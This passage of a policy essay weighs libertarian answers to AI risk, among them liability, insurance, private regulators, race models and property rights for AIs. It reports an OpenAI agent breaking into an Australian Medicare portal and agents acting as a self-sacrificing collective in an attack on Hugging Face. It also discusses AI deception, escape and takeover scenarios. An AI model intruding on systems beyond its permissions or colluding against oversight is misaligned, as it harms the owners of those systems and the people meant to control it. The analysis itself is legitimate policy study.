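Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a far more drastic bill in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman warned that the bill would damage growth, national security and freedom of speech. They cited a forecast of $10.3 trillion in AI investment between 2025 and 2032.

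Thierer and Thielman also accused Sanders of contradicting himself, since he had earlier wanted the government to own half of the leading AI companies and spend the profits on the public. The contradiction is not as clear as they suggest, because someone could want to ban superintelligence and still expect weaker AI to make plenty of money to share.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the secretary of homeland security slow down or shut down AI systems that the government considers powerful. Reason's article on Amodei counted it among several "absurd" proposals that would give the government sweeping powers over the industry.

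Minarchists could accept an emergency power to stop an AI system that was breaking into other people's computers, as OpenAI's model did at Hugging Face, because the state would be stopping an intrusion. But as Reason describes the bill, officials could also shut down any system they considered powerful, even if it had harmed nobody.

Londoño (2026) wrote in November, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, that members of the new Congress wanted heavy-handed rules but would have to get them past a presidential veto. He saw this as an opportunity for lighter rules that dealt with the main concerns.

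### Disagreements about facts and about principle

Much of the dispute in Washington is about how dangerous AI is, which is a question of fact. Londoño's arguments about medical breakthroughs and cyber defence would be much weaker if he became convinced that the next model had a 1 in 5 chance of killing millions of people, and Yudkowsky and Soares would have no reason to want a treaty if they became convinced that the chance was 1 in a billion. But some disagreements about principle would remain even if everyone agreed on the danger. A strict follower of Rothbard would still refuse to act before an overt attack, and Thiel might still prefer the danger to a world government.

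The competence of regulators is also largely a question of fact. Ibrahim (2026), in *Half the public wants to pause AI*, asks why officials should be better at measuring catastrophic risk than AI companies, which struggle to do it. Officials may not need to be better, because a company that understands a danger may still accept it if most of the damage would fall on other people. But officials who can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one will block the wrong models. If Ball's account of June 2026 is right, American officials were in roughly that position then.

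Regulation might even increase the danger. According to Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes, though it can also keep dangerous methods from criminals.

The size of the risk will probably remain uncertain for some time, so what libertarians want done depends heavily on who they think bears the burden of proof. Thierer puts it on whoever wants to restrict AI, because restrictions use force against people who have hurt nobody. Yudkowsky and Soares put it on whoever wants to build superintelligence, and a libertarian who counts a serious risk of death as aggression can agree with them.

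## Can liability and insurance make AI developers pay for the risks they impose?

Instead of banning a dangerous project or ignoring it, a court or government can make the developer pay for the danger. This appeals to many libertarians because a developer who is confident that a system is safe can go ahead and bear the cost of being wrong. The method works reasonably well for ordinary accidents, but an AI disaster could cost more than any company owns or kill everyone who could sue.

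### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued in 2023 that the way companies build AI violates free-market principles. He began with a factory whose lead dust threatens a neighbour's child. Most libertarians would agree that the factory's owner should pay for the harm. If the bill is high enough, the owner will switch to another metal or contain the dust.

Soares then considered people who can't pay for the damage they cause. Suppose 100 people each have a 1 per cent chance of causing damage worth ten times what they own. On average one of them will cause it, and the victims will recover only a tenth of their loss. If each of the 100 had put a tenth of their wealth into a pool, it could have paid the victims in full. Soares called taking such a risk without insurance "theft with extra steps", because the person who takes it keeps the profit if things go well and leaves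 other people with most of the loss if they don't.

Ordinary liability insurance is useless against extinction. An insurer would sell a developer a cheap policy against killing everyone, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Soares concluded that developers should pay the people they endanger in advance, in exchange for their agreement to bear the risk. He called this apocalypse insurance, although the developer would be buying permission. Nozick had considered paying everyone an activity endangers, but worried that this would be cumbersome.

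The price would depend on the size of the risk. Suppose people would accept a one-in-a-million chance of death for $10 each. A project with that chance of killing all eight billion of us would cost its developer $80 billion. At the same rate, a 1 per cent chance would cost $800 trillion, about seven times what the world produces in a year. Soares thinks the risk from present methods is high enough that no developer could afford the price, so all would have to stop.

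Soares nevertheless wants states to enforce a shutdown. He would prefer a world in which people simply refused to trade with anyone who didn't cover their liabilities, but he doubts that any institution could work out the payments and collect them. States already exist and have made agreements about nuclear weapons. He had spent years on technical research partly because he didn't expect governments to solve the problem, and he turned to them as a last resort when the research didn't work out.

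His scheme needs an agreed probability, but none exists. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the median expert put it at 3 per cent. One reader of Soares's argument valued the world at 20 years of its economic output and calculated that the industry would owe about $100 billion a year on the superforecasters' figure and nearly $800 billion on the experts'.

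Soares suggested using prediction markets to find the probability, but someone who bets on extinction and wins can't collect. One way around this is to pay that person first, as Bryan Caplan did in 2017 when he gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. The terms of such a bet also reflect interest rates and doubts about whether the borrower will repay, so they are a poor measure of the risk.

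Some people would not accept any price. Someone who is already rich might refuse to take a 16 per cent chance of death for any sum of money, and young children can't agree to anything. If everyone must consent, one refusal stops a project. If a court sets a price for the people who refuse, the exchange is no longer voluntary, and the scheme loses its main attraction for libertarians.

Whoever assessed the risk would also have great discretion. They would be charging people for harm that hadn't happened, and could stop almost any activity by raising the estimate. Courts' power to reject claims with no basis in fact doesn't help much here, because well-informed people's estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of ten or more. Somebody would then have to make developers pay. A boycott could work if nearly every supplier of chips and electricity joined it, but the same suppliers could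 then shut out an honest competitor, as Cowen and Sutter warned about protection agencies.

Economists would also object that a developer who had to pay for all the risk might abandon a project that most people would welcome, if Nordhaus is right that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the value they create. People who expected to benefit could agree to a lower payment, but developers might then offer mostly promises of future wealth. A company that planned to keep 10 per cent of that wealth and share the rest could cut its share to 9 per cent and claim that it had paid its debt, without making anything safer.

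These objections weaken the payment scheme more than they weaken Soares's premise that people should not impose risks they can't cover. That premise fits libertarian principles well, and it applies to any disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible, not only to extinction.

### When the damage exceeds the company

Lawyers call people judgment-proof if they can't pay the full damages a court might award. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that such people take too little care and do too many dangerous things, because they ignore the part of the harm they couldn't pay for.

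Suppose a project has a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, an expected cost of $10 billion. If the company behind it is worth $10 billion, it can lose no more than that, so it expects to pay only $100 million. Like the company in Dean Ball's cyberattack example, it would turn down safeguards whose benefit to the public far exceeded their cost. It would also go ahead with the project for a profit of $1 billion, even though the expected harm to everyone else is about ten times as much.

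Some AI companies are now worth far more than $10 billion, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The damage in Ball's example was several times the value he gave for Anthropic. Market value also overstates what victims could collect. Most of it reflects profits that investors expect, and those expectations might vanish on the day a company's model caused a catastrophe.

Limited liability adds to the problem, because shareholders can lose only what they invested. Rothbard defended this arrangement for debts, since lenders know about it and can refuse to lend. He thought it was an illegitimate privilege when a company injures strangers, but considered injury claims a minor part of what companies owe. Even if they are minor for a grocery chain, they would not be for a company whose product could do $1 trillion of damage.

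The usual remedy is compulsory insurance. A company worth $10 billion won't voluntarily pay $10 billion for full cover when it expects to lose only $100 million without it. If the law required full cover, the company would have to reduce the risk or give up the project. Cutting the chance of disaster from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would bring a fair premium down to $100 million. This works only if the insurer can observe how careful the company is, as boiler insurers could. Shavell later pointed out that when insurers can't observe this, full cover may make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for all the harm.

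Insurers can be judgment-proof too. In 2024, all US property and casualty insurers together had roughly $1.1 trillion in surplus to support every policy they had written. *Foom Liability*, a reply to the Hanson proposal of the same name, therefore proposes a smaller requirement, under which the most ambitious AI labs would carry insurance for something like $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. It argues that this would be better than a pause because whoever is financially responsible has a better reason than politicians to study the risks carefully. That is a good argument for involving insurers, but they would study only the losses they might have to pay. The fair premium for a $100 billion policy on the project in the example would be $1 billion, a tenth of the expected harm.

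### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants courts to charge developers for catastrophes that nearly happened. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he observes that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims, so a judgment afterward would be worthless. An Institute for Law & AI commentary on his proposal concludes that courts can hold developers responsible only through smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

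Weil would change American law in two ways. Victims now usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution. This is difficult if nobody knows a precaution that reliably works, as with much of alignment. Weil would have courts treat training and using unpredictable AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, for which the law imposes strict liability. He would also let courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, for the larger risk that an accident revealed. Courts now usually require proof of malice or recklessness before awarding such damages.

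Suppose the project with a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion of harm also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind. Damages of $100 billion for the smaller accident would cost the developer $10 billion on average, as much as the expected harm from the catastrophe. A company worth $200 billion could pay, so it would have a strong reason to prevent both. A company worth $10 billion couldn't pay, which is one reason Weil would also require insurance.

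A developer might respond by preventing the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. For example, it could stop a model from sending suspicious emails without reducing the model's tendency to deceive people. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. A court would find this hard to judge because experts disagree about what reduces that risk.

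Robin Hanson made a similar proposal in *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" is slang for the scenario in which an AI improves itself so fast that its owners lose control before they notice anything wrong. Hanson worries less about this than many people do, but wanted a policy that would cost little if the risk was low and help a lot if it was high. He reasoned that for every such catastrophe there would probably be many near misses, in which the AI tried to hide its plans and failed, or escaped but wasn't powerful enough to do much harm. He would make owners strictly liable for those, require them to carry insurance, and set the damages by a formula:

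D = (M + H) × F^N

D is what the owner pays, H is the harm to the victims, and M is a fixed sum, so that even a harmless incident costs the owner something. F is a number greater than 1, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had careless monitors, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, and stole other people's property. Each additional sign multiplies D by F.

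Hanson's formula gives courts less discretion than Weil's method, because a judge doesn't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Legislators have already started to define some of the same events. A July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, counts loss of control as a "critical safety incident", along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. But somebody still has to choose M and F in Hanson's formula, and people who disagree about the danger will want very different values.

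Both proposals depend on near misses being common. An AI clever enough to take over might also be clever enough to wait until it was sure of success, giving no warning. Weil accepts that his plan would not work well if developers expected few warnings. Yudkowsky thinks that sort of AI is likely, but he still wrote of Hanson's plan that if it were enforced worldwide, "I could see it actually helping." A rule in one country would not cover developers elsewhere.

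### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance requires somebody willing to sell it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

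An executive at the insurance broker Aon explained why insurers are reluctant to cover AI, saying they could pay for a $400 million loss at one company, but not for losses at thousands of companies caused by the same AI mistake. Insurance works best when accidents are independent. Fires in different towns roughly average out from year to year, but a fault in a popular model could affect all its users at once.

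AI developers have had trouble getting enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new kinds of AI risk, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle large claims.

In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses that businesses suffer when an AI tool performs worse than expected. If a chatbot that used to answer 95 per cent of questions correctly slipped to 85 per cent, the policy might pay. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, wrote a safety standard for AI agents, arranges audits against it, and offers insurance to companies that pass. Boiler insurers did much the same, and AI insurers, like them, will learn much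 less about rare disasters than about everyday failures.

Nuclear power had the same difficulty. In the 1950s American insurers would cover only about $60 million of damage per reactor, far less than a serious accident might cost, and companies wouldn't build reactors without more protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped everyone's total liability at the combined amount of private and government cover. Operators now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about any damage beyond that.

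Three Mile Island, the worst American nuclear power accident, led to only about $71 million in claims. In 2016, Japan's government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, then nearly $190 billion. Many libertarians call the American cap on nuclear liability a subsidy, and they are right that victims or taxpayers would bear the costs above the cap if an accident on Fukushima's scale happened in the United States. Operators would probably take more care, and perhaps build fewer plants, if they had to insure the full amount.

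The shared pool is more attractive than the cap because it gives each operator a reason to worry about the others. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. AI developers could copy this arrangement. If five of them each promised $50 billion towards any member's accident, victims could collect $250 billion, a quarter of the damages from a $1 trillion disaster. Each developer would also want to know what the other four were building.

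### Private regulators

Private firms other than insurers could also supervise developers. In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would take away the licence of any that failed.

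For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum rate of serious crashes. One private regulator might use simulations and another road tests, and crash statistics would show whose customers met the target. Hayek's followers can welcome this because officials don't have to know the best method in advance. Anarcho-capitalists would object that the state still forces companies to buy regulation and decides who may sell it.

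Companies will be tempted to choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark relied on government oversight to prevent this. That could work for cars, but if the target were, for example, less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of an engineered pandemic, a careless regulator and an excellent one would probably both report no pandemics for years, so officials couldn't tell them apart by results.

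They would have to judge the regulators' methods, which are still immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal rules, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that "do not yet exist". Requiring audits might encourage people to develop those methods, but until they exist, an auditor's approval could give false confidence.

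A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. It stalled in committee. The protection would have given developers a reason to pay for certification, but it would also have made it harder for people harmed by a certified model to get compensation. An insurer that covers a dangerous product has to pay when the product causes harm, whereas a certifier that approves one may lose only its reputation. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by making certifiers share the liability.

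In 2026, Anthropic gave members of Congress a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the labs and their leading models. Labs could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. But an evaluator who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to please the lab. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell the government within 72 hours. The government could then block the model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

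*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in December that two other federal bills, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, would also use private verification organisations. A White House task force gave leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how liability might work. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending for an internal test. After failing to get private data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the agent read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file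 on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. It didn't tell Services Australia, which runs the portal, until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the message until the next afternoon.

On libertarian principles, this was an intrusion on someone else's property, and the victim could demand compensation. If courts treated the agent as an employee, Rothbard's rule that employers shouldn't pay for their employees' wrongs would leave the victim unable to collect, because an AI agent has no money. It makes more sense to treat the agent as OpenAI's tool. Under strict liability, Services Australia then wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

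Ordinary damages would still have been tiny. The deputy prime minister called the breach unacceptable but "relatively minor". If the investigation and repairs cost $1 million, the bill would hardly affect OpenAI, which the computer scientist Toby Walsh valued at a trillion dollars in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). Walsh thought OpenAI could have prevented the attack by disconnecting the computer from the internet, but that might have cost more than $1 million in lost research.

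Hanson's formula would have produced a larger bill. Four of his eight signs could apply: the software was an agent, it could do many kinds of task, it took data that didn't belong to its owner, and a court might find that OpenAI had monitored it carelessly. If M is also $1 million and F is 3, OpenAI would owe $162 million with all four signs, or $18 million if the court accepted only two. With four signs and F set at 10, it would owe $20 billion. The formula would therefore have given OpenAI a reason to be more careful, but the strength of that reason would depend almost entirely on F, and nobody has agreed on its value.

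A large penalty could also have encouraged OpenAI to keep quiet. Services Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI reported it, and OpenAI had the records of what its agent did. If a company would pay $162 million whether it reported an incident or was caught hiding it, and it expects a 20 per cent chance of being caught, hiding the incident lowers its expected payment to about $32 million. The penalty for concealment would have to exceed $810 million for reporting to be cheaper. Liability for near misses therefore needs to come with a duty to report them and some way of catching companies that don't. Australia's government is considering compulsory reporting as part of national standards it expects to introduce in 2027.

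Walsh wanted Australia to prosecute OpenAI, but Blaine Hattie, a lawyer Information Age interviewed, said that would be difficult. Unauthorised access to restricted data can be a crime, but a prosecutor has to prove intention or knowledge. An AI agent can't legally have either, so the prosecutor would have to attribute the intention or knowledge to the company or a person, even though nobody at OpenAI had directed the agent to break in.

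### Bills to make developers liable

In the United States, the Trump administration came to prefer lawsuits to new safety rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported that experts doubted whether existing American law covered agents that act against their makers' wishes. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected conflicts over who should pay, since one company may build a model and another may deploy it.

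Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A year earlier, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they published details of their models (VentureBeat, 2025, *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*). Rothbard's followers should dislike the RISE Act, because it would take claims away from victims without their consent.

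The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reported renewed calls for one after the year's incidents with AI agents.

The most ambitious American proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican released as a discussion draft in December 2026. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This fits the Medicare case closely, since OpenAI said that its models had taken "actions we did not intend". The wording seems less suited to misuse. If a terrorist asks a model to help him make a virus and it does, the developer's lawyers could argue that the model did what its user intended.

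The draft supplements lawsuits with other measures. An outline published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) included civil penalties, which could punish a dangerous incident even when the victim lost little. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a model. Most libertarians would reject those powers but might accept the liability. Without the evaluators or an insurer to do their job, however, the public would depend on each developer's fear of being sued, and developers have little reason to fear damages beyond what they could pay.

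## Would markets still protect people from AI more capable than they are?

In most industries, customers can leave a bad seller for a better one, and property rights stop others from taking what they own. Powerful AI could weaken both protections. Competition might push developers to take less care, and property might not protect people for long if they can no longer earn a living or bargain effectively.

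### The race between developers

James Miller, an economist who wrote a free-market textbook, argues in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* that the risk from AI combines nearly everything that markets handle badly. He starts with a noisy bakery, whose few neighbours can bargain with it, perhaps accepting the noise in return for free bread. If the bakery pollutes a whole city, too many people are affected to bargain, but a government can measure the air and set limits. If the pollution spreads around the world, governments have to agree with each other. If the harm comes years later, politicians have little reason to act now. People may also disagree about whether the pollution is harmful at all. Miller thinks AI has all these features, along with trillions of dollars of possible profit.

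He also thinks conscience will do little to slow the work. A researcher who expects AI to kill everyone can reason that quitting would only bring in a slightly worse replacement. One reader objected that this doesn't excuse a chief executive, who decides what the whole company does.

Miller treats the danger mainly as an externality, but developers would die in an extinction too, so they have a selfish reason to be careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) explained why that reason might not be enough. In their model, each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team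 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose Alpha has a capability of 0.8 and Beta has 0.5, both know this, and e is 0.5, so Beta values Alpha's safe success half as much as its own. If Alpha took every precaution, Beta could win with a safety level just under 0.7. That would be worth almost 0.7 to Beta, compared with 0.5 for letting Alpha win, so Beta would cut its precautions and Alpha would have to cut its own to stay ahead. Alpha can stop cutting when its safety level reaches 0.6, because Beta could then win only by going below 0.3, and a 0.3 chance of its own success is worth no more to Beta than a 0.6 chance of Alpha's. Alpha wins the race, with a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

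When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example that is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. If Beta's capability were 0.7, nearly as high as Alpha's, Alpha's safety level would fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would rise to 80 per cent. Libertarians usually want close competition in a market, but here it makes disaster more likely, and so does adding competitors. If enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

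Knowing more about rivals can also be dangerous. When two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the average chance of disaster falls from 67 to 50 per cent. The model covers only information about capability, so it doesn't imply that companies should hide their safety work. Armstrong and his co-authors thought trust, joint projects and mergers could all reduce the danger. Miller similarly suggested letting AI firms collude, though he admitted they might become too powerful.

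The model assumes that the first team takes everything and that every precaution slows a team down. These assumptions favour recklessness, so the percentages aren't forecasts. Real customers may prefer a careful developer, because an AI that ignores its instructions is a bad product. Dario Amodei of Anthropic hopes that what he calls "market-like forces" will spread good practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he finds that this makes those companies more interested in the practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this method but thinks Anthropic's own standards are far too low and that its example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

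### Six weeks, or two to three days

Anthropic provided a small test of these ideas on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to areas such as alignment.

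The leader in the race model behaves roughly this way, spending its lead on safety. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it spent half of that lead. Miller is still right that any firm that slows down risks being overtaken, but a firm with a lead can evidently take some of that risk.

Anthropic's delay of one training run will probably do little to postpone dangerous AI, because the company did not stop its research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thought its model slightly understated the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

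Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help make future models more capable. The AI Futures Project expected this to matter more. If the wait applied throughout the period when AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model and found that even 60 days would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

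Anthropic's purpose was to make the next model safer, so days of delay don't fully measure what it did. If 100 people work on alignment for six weeks, they do 600 person-weeks of work that might not otherwise have happened. But in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A company that is a few months ahead can't delay that long without losing its lead.

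Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay, and its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI*. Investors may have approved of the caution, or decided that six weeks wouldn't cost the company much. Some readers of the announcement suspected that Anthropic would have been doing other kinds of training at that point anyway. Outsiders can't easily check whether that is true, which makes it hard for a market to reward real caution over the appearance of it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar point about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions.

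### Could rival AIs restrain each other?

Robin Hanson thinks that having many competitors makes AI safer. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he points out that other armies limit what any army can do, and that workers can leave an employer who mistreats them. An AI cleverer than people would still face other AIs, and people would have their own AI advisers. If a taxi-scheduling AI stopped sending taxis to customers, the taxi firm would notice and replace it. An AI running a whole company might ignore the investors and do more damage, but Hanson notes that people already have ways to deal with managers and generals who stage coups. In a passage reprinted in *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023), he expects "lawful capitalism", with many similarly able AIs competing in each field.

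Hanson assumes that AI will improve gradually and that no system will get far ahead of the rest. The second assumption has held up well so far, since the leading American companies are only months apart, but the first looks weaker. In a 2023 passage quoted in *While I've written on this many times before*, he expected the transition to take roughly a decade, leaving plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems. He added that the chatbots of the time were nothing like self-improving agents with hidden intentions. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

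Rival AIs would also stop restraining each other if they began to cooperate. Amodei wrote that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", and that some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. They all came from one company, so the attack doesn't show that AIs from competing companies would cooperate. But if a few models do most of the world's work, a bank's AI and the AI that audits it could be copies of the same system, with the same faults and perhaps the same aims.

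A balance of power offers less protection against side effects. Two armies may deter each other from conquest and still destroy the village between them. Hanson relies on liability insurance to cover harm to bystanders, but insurance works only up to the amount that somebody can pay.

In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed deliberately speeding up defensive technologies that don't put anyone in charge of the people they protect, such as vaccines, air filters and more secure software. This approach suits libertarians because an office can install filters that remove a virus from the air without knowing who made the virus or asking a government to watch every laboratory. The market may provide too few filters, though, because they also protect the people office workers live with, who don't pay for them.

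Defence may also have limits. Nielsen thinks there could be "dominant" recipes for ruin, which no other technology could defend against. He thinks a plausible example is self-replicating machines that are easy to build and hard to stop. The only protection against such recipes would be not to develop them. He also argues that the basic danger is the power AI confers, so an AI that perfectly obeyed a doomsday cult would be no safer than one that obeyed nobody. Buterin doesn't rely on defence alone, and suggested in 2025 that the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency.

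### Living on what people own

If AI stays peaceful but does every job better and more cheaply than people can, wages might fall below what a person needs to live on. Hanson answers that people can live on what they own, as pensioners do now. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he argues that modest savings today could be enough for many people's descendants to survive, provided property rights are secure in the future.

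People could become better off even if their wealth grows more slowly than the economy. If AI makes the economy a hundred times larger and someone's $20,000 of shares rises only tenfold, that person has $200,000 to spend on goods that may have become much cheaper. But richer bidders might still take things that nobody can make more of, such as the sea views Hanson mentions. Farmland would be a more serious case. If AIs wanted it for solar panels and data centres, a person whose wealth had risen tenfold would lose an auction to bidders whose wealth had risen a hundredfold.

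People who own nothing would depend on charity, since libertarians reject taxing some people to support others. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) notes that economists usually expect the winners from new technology to gain more than the losers lose, but that this argument is less persuasive when the winners may never compensate the losers. He also points out that motors replaced physical work and created more mental work, whereas AI replaces mental work. He expects larger organisations with fewer people directing them.

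All this assumes that AIs would respect human property. Hanson defends this assumption in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. Workers could rob pensioners today, but the robbery would be hard to organise, and everyone who took part would worry about which group would be robbed next. Pensioners also have friends and business partners who would warn them and object. He expects the same obstacles to protect people from AIs, as long as AIs gain power gradually and lawfully and remain closely involved with people.

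His comparison leaves out an important reason pensioners are safe. Most workers expect to become pensioners, but no AI expects to become human. AIs would also be less afraid of being next if humans lost their property, because the line between humans and AIs is much easier to draw than the line between one group of people and another. A legal system can also protect some people's property while ignoring others'. Courts in the American South enforced contracts between slaveholders for generations without letting enslaved people own anything.

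### Property for AIs

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would give AIs a stake in the same legal order. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that people and AIs will otherwise face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Suppose peace gives each side 3, a surprise attack gives the attacker 4 and the victim 0, and a mutual attack gives each side 1. A side that attacks gets 4 instead of 3 if the other is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1, when they could each have had 3 by staying peaceful.

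Salib and Goldstein think AIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue. They expect these rights to lead to many small trades that benefit both humans and AIs, which a war would end. If a surprise attack gains the attacker 1 unit and trade gains each side an extra 0.5 a year, a side that expects at least three more years of trade would lose more than it gained by attacking. *The case for AI property rights* similarly argues that an AI without rights has nothing to lose from a revolt, whereas one with property rights could work, invest and buy what it wants, even if it only wants paperclips.

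Salib and Goldstein argue for AI rights as a way to protect people, so their argument doesn't depend on whether an AI is conscious or owns itself. Rights-based libertarians would have to address that question, because if an AI owns itself, the company that built it is holding a slave, and if it doesn't, it has no natural right to what it earns.

Trade gives an AI a reason not to attack people only while they have something it wants to buy. If an AI can make nearly everything for itself, a year of trade with people might be worth 0.01 to it instead of 0.5, and it would have to expect more than a century of trade before it gained more from peace than from attack. It might still respect people's property because it relies on the same courts in its dealings with other AIs. This is a better reason for hope than trade, but the AIs would have to believe that robbing humans would undermine those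 courts.

### How owners could become poor without a theft

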